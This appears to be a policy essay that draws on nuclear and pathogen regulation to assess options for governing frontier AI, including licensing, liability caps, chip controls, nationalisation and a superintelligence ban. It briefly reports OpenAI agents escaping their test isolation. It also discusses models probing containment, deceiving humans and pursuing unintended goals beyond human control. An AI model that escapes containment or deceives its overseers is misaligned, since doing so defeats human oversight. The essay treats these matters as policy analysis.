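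Eight years later, the same rivalry led Congress to loosen government control. Britain and the Soviet Union were developing civilian reactors, and American officials feared that other countries would align with the Soviet Union if it got ahead. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence and gave them access to technical data. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to them.

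A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to load fuel and run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could grant the permit while some safety questions were still open. This was reasonable when nobody had much experience with reactors, but the AEC also had a duty to promote nuclear power. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts found too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The AEC then granted a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor.

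The construction permit did not allow the reactor to operate, but regulators find it harder to refuse an operating licence once somebody has paid for the plant. A developer that had spent billions on an approved training run would put similar pressure on the officials deciding whether to allow deployment.

Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on an Illinois plant without government help. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of public cover, a figure that Senator Clinton Anderson chose rather arbitrarily. Anderson used the same bill to make the AEC hold public hearings on reactor applications and publish its safety experts' reports. The AEC disliked these reforms but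 accepted them to get the insurance.

Congressional staff had also considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. By the early 1970s, the AEC had lost much of the public's trust. For example, when experiments raised doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, the AEC rushed out interim rules in 1971 to avoid delaying new plants. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon asked for an agency that could license plants faster. *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted the split. President Ford signed the split into law in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The new NRC took over licensing, and another agency took over research and development.

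None of these four nuclear laws followed a reactor accident that harmed the public, whereas Congress strengthened drug regulation mostly after poisonings. Rivalry with the Soviet Union led Congress first to keep companies out of nuclear technology and then to let them in. A government that took the final say over frontier models might likewise return it to companies once it wanted faster growth.

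The history is also relevant to where to put an AI regulator. The shortage of experts was a real reason to keep promotion and regulation together in 1956, and it is a problem for CAISI now. But Congress took 18 years to separate them, and by then many people no longer believed what the AEC said about safety.

### What the liability cap covers

Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act to 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how it works. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large American reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This brings the total to $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a possible surcharge. The industry owes nothing above that amount, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest.

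No American accident has come close to the limit. Claims from the worst one, at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has reportedly cost the public more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Owners would also contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount.

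The shared fund gives each nuclear plant owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The mutual insurer that Trout proposes for AI developers could have the same effect, but it would have far fewer members. If five developers each promised $10 billion, they would cover 5% of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

*Catastrophic Liability* proposes following the Price-Anderson model by capping AI developers' liability if they accept certification by a federal body. It also notes that nuclear operators stay liable for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate, which would be a useful rule for developers whose weights might be stolen. However, Price-Anderson, passed in 1957, is weak evidence for a voluntary exchange of certification for a liability cap. Reactor operators already needed a licence, and they still needed one after the cap was introduced. Congress also offered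 the cap because companies were reluctant to build reactors without one. AI developers are already building frontier models, so the public would get less in return for limiting their liability.

### Pathogen research and the power of the purse

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities. Some of these experiments make a virus deadlier or help it spread, so that scientists can learn which natural strains are dangerous or how to design vaccines. An accident could start the kind of epidemic the research is meant to prevent.

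In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and smallpox, and scientists had argued for several years about experiments that let bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The government asked privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. Reviewers had to ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question equally well. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks lacks this second requirement.

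A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had already prepared for it when President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May. The order set a 120-day deadline, which the White House missed. A geneticist who had advised on the drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

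The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Trump's order had also suspended federal funding for research that might turn out to be dangerous, and the suspension was to last until agencies had set up the new reviews. Officials who can halt an activity until they finish writing the rules have little reason to hurry. This is another argument for giving any halt to AI development an end date.

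The 2026 policy bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm to society by, for example, making an organism more transmissible or resistant to treatment. An independent board reviews borderline proposals, with a target of 90 days. The policy has much less force where the government isn't paying:

| Who pays | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| The federal government pays for the project | Bans dangerous research and requires review of borderline cases |
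| Someone else pays, but the institution receives other federal life-sciences funding | Requires the institution to report the research every year, and encourages it to prevent dangerous work |
| The institution receives no federal funding | Encourages similar oversight, and warns that refusal may affect future funding |

According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new statute. Separate rules require anyone who holds certain listed pathogens, including private laboratories, to register, but a newly engineered organism may not be on the list.

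Scientists disagree about whether the policy goes too far even where it applies. ASM (2026), the main American society of microbiologists, warned that the policy's broad categories could weaken the response to future outbreaks. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter controls, thought the policy could prove either too permissive or too restrictive. Much depends on how officials interpret phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences", which is about as vague as "foreseeable and material risk" in AI laws.

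A bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters would give an independent commission the final decision on grants for risky research, which now belongs to the agencies that fund it. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports this, partly on the grounds that the National Institutes of Health should not be trusted to judge research it pays for. The case for splitting the Atomic Energy Commission was similar. But the bill covers only grants, so the commission would have no control over research done without them.

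This gap would exempt nearly all frontier AI development, because private investors and customers pay for most of it. Suppose a university receives $500 million a year in federal life-sciences funding. The policy's maximum penalty, a five-year funding ban, would cost it $2.5 billion, and it might have to close laboratories. An AI developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and $200 million in federal contracts would lose only 0.4% of its revenue. To close the gap, Congress would need to pass a law that applies to developers whether or not they take public money.

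The pathogen policy also places few restrictions on AI itself. It does not prohibit using a computer to design a dangerous organism, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. It applies once a researcher seeks federal funding to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy calls for monitoring AI in biology but does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

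### Six conditions for control

Governments have found nuclear technology easier to control than pathogens, largely because it meets more of the following conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear technology | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a scarce material that officials can count | Yes | No, because pathogens multiply | Partly for chips, but not for weights |
| Its facilities are visible | Mostly | Not small laboratories | Yes for large training runs, but not for running a few copies |
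| It began inside the state | Yes | Partly, through public funding | No |
| Civil and military uses are easy to separate | Partly | No | No |
| Engineers understand how it fails | Partly, after decades of experience | Partly | Not yet |
| Governments can keep the knowledge secret | Only for a time | Rarely, because scientists publish | Only for a time |

### Chips as uranium

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling chips much as governments control nuclear material. One, by Mauricio Baker, argues that if inspectors focused on hardware and developed their methods in advance, verifying an AI treaty could be no harder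 than the nuclear weapons verification they have already handled.

This is the best argument for the nuclear comparison, because it relies on something physical that the two technologies share.

However, inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting nuclear material. Uranium is easier to detect because it is radioactive, and inspectors can tell from a sample's composition what it could be used for. The isotope that splits easily makes up less than 5% of the uranium in most power reactor fuel, whereas weapons usually need about 90%. By contrast, the same chips could train a model to predict the weather or to break into computer networks, so inspectors would also have to find out what the owner was doing with them.

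Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips and each copy then runs on eight. If inspectors can reliably find any group of 5,000 chips or more, they will notice the training run. But someone who stole the weights could run more than 600 copies on a group too small for them to find reliably. Making these copies requires no further training, whereas each additional nuclear bomb requires more uranium or plutonium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models, which spread easily once their weights are released or leaked.

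Better training methods, which make compute thresholds outdated, also weaken the parallel with uranium. If the number of chips needed to produce a given ability halves every year, the 50,000-chip run will need fewer than 5,000 after a little over three years, and inspectors might miss it. They would still notice the leading developers, whose newest models would probably need as many chips as ever. Chip controls could therefore help a public body decide who reaches a dangerous ability first, but would only delay its spread to everyone else. The delay could be valuable if people used it to repair software or prepare vaccines.

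Controls on chips also need the cooperation of other countries. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve American dominance. A later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did better, but according to one analysis in Hatz's review, it became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China would have similar reasons to distrust chip controls that kept it permanently behind.

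### A technology that companies already own

In 1954 the government had the data, the fuel and the laboratories that companies needed, so it could set conditions before letting them into the industry. Frontier AI developers already have the models, the staff and most of the computers. A public body would have to take decisions away from them while depending on them for much of the knowledge needed to make those decisions. The nuclear history therefore gives little support to the idea that a government could easily take over AI development.

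The distinction between civil and military use is of limited help, even for nuclear technology. Holt (2026), in *Nuclear Energy*, describes keeping American nuclear exports out of foreign weapons programmes as a long-standing goal, and reports that plans for reactors in new countries have raised fresh doubts about international controls. The distinction is even less helpful for AI, because a model's ability to find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. A licence that allowed only "civilian" models would therefore not separate safe models from dangerous ones.

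Secrecy would not solve the problem. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs during the Second World War despite strict security at Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the bomb. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes that important AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under such security. The Soviet Union still needed fissile material to use the stolen designs and did not test a bomb until 1949, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights has a finished model. Tight security is therefore more important for weights than it was for bomb designs, and authorities could reasonably require it before allowing a firm to train a model.

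### What Three Mile Island adds

Engineers also knew much less about how reactors could fail than they thought, and less than the comparison with reactors assumes. The industry and its regulators had considered a break in a large pipe the most likely cause of a loss of cooling water, but in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open. The control panel did not make clear what was happening, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the reactor's core melted. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

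The plant's strong outer building kept in almost all the radioactive material. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million. This protection did not depend on anyone having predicted the accident. AI regulators need barriers of this kind, since researchers know even less about how a frontier model might fail than engineers knew about reactors. The nearest equivalent is to isolate a model from outside networks during tests. But a model, unlike a melting core, can look for weaknesses in its barriers, and OpenAI's agents got out of their isolation in July 2026.

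After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted no new operating licences until February 1980. It did not need evidence against each waiting plant, whereas an authority that could only stop AI models, not license them, would need it for each model. Congress had separated nuclear regulation from promotion four years before the accident. This independence gave safety officials more authority, but they still did not know which accident to expect.

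### The best case for each comparison

*Catastrophic Liability* considers civilian nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the four industries it studies, because an accident in either field could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. It accepts critics' point that AI lacks the centralised control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons, but says that the comparison with reactors avoids this objection. That reply works for the question of who should pay but is weaker on the question of control, because AI models, unlike reactors, can be copied and downloaded. The paper's warning about Fukushima applies despite this difference. It reports that, before the disaster, Japan's system of nuclear oversight let people complete the formal safety procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A developer could do the same with a safety framework.

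Hatz defends such comparisons more broadly, arguing that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because the differences show which policies will not work. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not give officials a rule they can apply directly to AI.

Pathogen research is in some ways a better parallel than nuclear technology, although writers on AI use it less. A few researchers can put everyone at risk, the danger starts in the laboratory before anyone publishes or sells anything, and other people can copy the result. Scientists also cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, just as developers cannot fully predict a model's abilities before training it. The main difference is commercial. Almost no one would buy a more dangerous virus, so a ban costs its developers little revenue, while a ban on a frontier model could cost billions of dollars and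 deprive millions of people of a useful tool.

The 2026 pathogen policy includes one rule that AI regulators could copy without controlling any material or funding. If federally funded work unexpectedly looks like banned research, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to halt a training run or internal test as soon as a model showed a specified dangerous ability, before any harm occurred. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, by contrast, applies to incidents such as a loss of control. The AI rule would still rely on the developer to notice the ability, so an outside evaluator would need access to the results during the work.

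## Public ownership and legal bans

A rule that stops a training run when a dangerous ability appears still lets a company decide whether to start the run. Public ownership and legal bans would take away that decision too. Public ownership lets the state decide what to train, use and release, whereas a ban is a single decision by the legislature that applies to every developer, with no way to apply for permission.

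### What a government gets for its shares

President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading American AI developers in September 2026 but said the government "might" take stakes in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He pointed to the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times).

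A 5% shareholder cannot stop a release, because the other shareholders can outvote it and shareholders rarely vote on individual products anyway. A government that wanted control could ask for a "golden share", which lets its holder veto particular decisions regardless of the size of its stake. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share in an AI developer could cover training runs and releases, but none of the offers reported in 2026 included one.

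Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50% public stake in the large AI companies. That could give the government a veto over anything shareholders vote on, if its shares carried voting rights.

Owning a stake in an AI developer can also weaken the government as a regulator. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would lose a tenth of its value by holding back a dangerous model. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $2.5 billion, and one with 50% would lose $25 billion. The smaller stake gives officials a reason to want the release without giving them enough votes as shareholders to prevent it. If the government owned shares in only some developers, it would also have a reason to treat their competitors more harshly.

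### Contracts, public projects and nationalisation

A government can direct a private company without owning any of it. A contract lets the government control what it buys, but the company can still sell a different version to everyone else. Emergency law gives the government more power. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first. But Congress designed the act to increase factory production, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run.

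The state could also build its own models. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* proposes federally funded models as a public service, similar to a public option in health care. The government would control their training and deployment. Private developers would continue their own work, so the plan would add another developer of advanced models without restraining the others.

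A single state-led project would restrain private firms only if a law also stopped everyone outside the project from developing high-risk AI. The United States passed such a law for nuclear technology in 1946, when it created a government monopoly. Full nationalisation would also need a legal ban. A government that bought every leading developer would control their models, but their former employees could start a new company the next month.

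| Form | Who decides on risky training and deployment |
|---|---|
| Minority stake | The company, unless the shares carry a veto |
| Contract | The state for what it buys, and the company for everything else |
| Emergency law | The state, within the limits of the order |
| Public project beside private firms | The state for its own models, and companies for theirs |
| Single state-led project | The state, if the law stops everyone else |
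| Full nationalisation | The state for the firms it takes over, but not for new ones |

Public ownership cannot replace licensing or a ban, because a state that owned every existing developer would still need a law against unlicensed newcomers to control all risky development.

### Who wants nationalisation, and why

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says control of it is a question of sovereignty. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

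If Hubinger is right, nationalisation would give the government ownership of a technology with a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. The danger would fall only if officials then built it more carefully or stopped building it. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalisation would put AI under the same government that tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on mass surveillance.

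Ackerman's plan would also face legal trouble. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but in 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Even if Congress authorized a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. Buying five developers worth $500 billion each would cost $2.5 trillion.

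Ackerman rightly complains that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something deadly or just exaggerating. But an independent evaluator with full access could find out for much less than $2.5 trillion.

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, made a broader case in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the industry. The DBS Economics & Strategy podcast episode *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett* lists their arguments as public safety, strategic importance, fair distribution and a "common imperative". Khanna (2026) explains their reasoning in *Who should own AI?*, a column for Singapore's Straits Times. AI could help attackers disrupt power grids or design a pathogen, and a few companies could turn their economic power into political power. The public also paid for decades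 of the underlying research and produced the data models learn from, so perhaps it deserves a dividend.

Only the safety argument requires control over training and deployment. A government can pay the public a dividend from non-voting shares or a tax and still leave every dangerous decision to the companies. The companies seem happy with this arrangement. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, and Anthropic has endorsed similar ideas, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Trump's interest in a stake also seems to be mainly about money. "It would make 'em rich", he said of the American people in June (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

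Khanna would rather have the state regulate AI companies than own them. He divides the industry into frontier models, the chips and data centres they run on, and the thousands of companies that build applications. The risk of catastrophe comes mainly from the models, so he sees no safety reason for a state to own a chip factory or a start-up. He is cautious about nationalising even the models, because governments are rarely creative builders. Nationalised laboratories might produce safer AI, but they would probably also develop it more slowly and make it less capable. Someone who fears disaster may welcome the slower pace, especially if safety research continues in the meantime.

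He also argues that no state can control code that people have already downloaded. This is true of published weights, but not of the newest private models, which are still on their developers' computers. Singapore builds applications and has no leading developer to nationalise, so acting as a referee is almost its only choice in any case.

Adam Thierer rejects both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets are a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and the bad ones fail. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees a danger to free speech, since the government would control a technology that people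 use to communicate.

The argument from discovery is strong for most products, where everyone learns something from a failure and its investors lose money, but it does not work for a failure that nobody can recover from. The argument from liberty is harder to answer, because a model that millions of people consult would give any government a powerful way to shape opinion. But this argument counts more against government ownership of models than against inspecting them for a few listed dangers, and Thierer himself prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations to ownership.

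### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

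The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have covered systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The change matters less than it seems, because a separate rule would apply much sooner. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even internally, that showed a single "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes several of them. They include the ability to:

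- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A licensing system would then apply to systems the ban doesn't cover. Developers would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

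Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Because the pause has no fixed end date, it could last much longer than its sponsors intend, as the suspension of funding for risky pathogen research did. But it would also give developers a strong reason to lobby for the department's budget, since they would have to wait if Congress underfunded the department. Under most proposals, developers gain freedom if the regulator is too weak to act.

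### Whether it would ban today's models

When announcing the bill, its sponsors said today's models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. Reason therefore concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw the models that leading developers now have. The developers' customers might be breaking the law too, since the ban covers deployment and funding.

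At the bill's launch in September, Casar had said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he described superintelligence as AI that people cannot control or turn off. Neither remark answers the criticism. A small medical model would probably be safe from the ban, but a court would apply the words "could lead to", not Casar's description. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let some developers keep their models, but removing a model's hacking skills would also make it worse at repairing software.

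Sanders and Casar could reply that they want to stop any model that helps build its successors. If so, the bill covers today's models deliberately, but Congress should vote on that openly. The bill also needs clearer limits because it would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Few researchers could tell in advance whether a prosecutor would think their model "greatly" accelerated research, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand.

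Congress could set a measurable limit by banning AI systems that can triple the pace of AI progress by themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the increase. By that estimate, AI use alone raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 times the earlier one. The ban would therefore leave today's models lawful but prohibit a much faster feedback loop. The law would have to guarantee access to company records, which are needed to measure the pace.

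Casar now says that a priority for the next Congress is a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need a definition even more.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears still oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country. "Permanent" is slightly misleading, since any later Congress could repeal the law, but the ban does prevent a regulator from granting an exception under pressure from a company or a president. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's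 *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### The case for a general halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most complete case for stopping. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers shape a model's goals only indirectly, by adjusting its weights until its behaviour scores well in training, and that many different goals could produce the same good scores. They argue that a system much more capable than people would have options it never had in training, and might use them to pursue goals that nobody intended. Engineers usually learn from failures, but in their view this one would leave no chance to learn, because people would be unable to stop the system and nobody would survive.

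None of these steps depends on who owns the developer. A government that took over OpenAI would inherit its training methods and its ignorance about what they produce. *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their models under control, while people in the industry trust that regulation will fix things. Google's chief executive called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that a higher risk makes humanity more likely to rally against it.

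Yudkowsky and Soares also say that no one can win a race to superintelligence while the technical problem is unsolved, because the first country to build it would have an accident. Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The weakest step in the argument is the one from unknown goals to disaster. Current models sometimes misbehave in ways their developers did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but they mostly do what people ask. It is uncertain whether a much more capable system would still do so. Better training might also solve the problem gradually, in which case a careful developer, public or private, could eventually go ahead.

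A halt can be justified without certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and would otherwise prevent 20 million of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would lead to at most 20 million additional deaths. The delay would be worthwhile if safety research during that year cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points, since 0.25% of 8 billion is 20 million. Counting future generations, as well as people alive today, would favour caution more strongly.

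The calculation supports a long halt only if researchers keep learning how to make the system safer, or if the aim is never to build superintelligence. A law that stopped all advanced AI work could therefore defeat its own purpose by stopping safety experiments too. A ban should let researchers study existing models under strict security.

Foreign developers limit what one country can achieve. In the earlier example of ten developers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, a single authority over the seven American ones cut the chance of a release from 65% to 34%. Banning all seven would cut it only to 27%, because the three foreign developers could still make the mistake. A national ban would therefore reduce the risk only slightly more than a competent authority would, and it would also block every safe model that the authority would have allowed. The ban would have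 a bigger advantage if American officials misjudged the danger much more often than one time in ten. A ban would also slow foreign developers somewhat, because they learn from American models.

The bill's sponsors know about this problem. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the domestic pause would take effect even without an agreement.

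### When ownership adds safety

Licensing is too weak when nobody knows how to show that a system is safe. A strict licensing authority would then refuse every application, which amounts to a ban, but officials would face a new application for an expensive system every few months and might eventually give in. A legislature that believes no evidence could yet be good enough should ban these systems by law.

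Ownership does not help there, since the state could not show that the system was safe either. It helps more when people know what precautions are needed but a private company cannot be trusted to take them or cannot afford to. One example is a developer that runs out of money. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes a public takeover of both companies if investors abandon them, partly to return them to safe development in the public interest. Another reason for a takeover is that a bankrupt developer's creditors would want to sell its most valuable assets, including the model weights, and its security staff might leave before the sale. A licensing authority could forbid a dangerous sale but could not pay the security staff.

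The same proposal would align salaries with the civil service and let unhappy employees go elsewhere. This is fair to taxpayers but risky for safety, because the government would own the models without keeping many of the people who understand them.

A state-led project might also protect model weights better against foreign spies, and it would end the race between domestic companies. A waiting period or a security rule could achieve much of this without a purchase, so before buying anything, the government should have to explain why those measures would fail.

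The main danger of public ownership is that it removes the outside regulator. Officials who can refuse a company's application may find it much harder to refuse their own minister's project, especially if it is secret and the military wants the result. Government immunity may also prevent people harmed by the project from suing.

A publicly owned AI developer can still be subject to an independent regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned company, runs nuclear reactors under licences that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse or suspend. By contrast, the Department of Energy largely regulates the safety of its own nuclear weapons sites, and the independent board that oversees them can recommend changes but not order them. A public AI developer regulated like the Tennessee Valley Authority would need a separate body's permission before a dangerous training run,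 just as a private one would. If it were regulated like the weapons sites, officials could start the run even if outside overseers objected.
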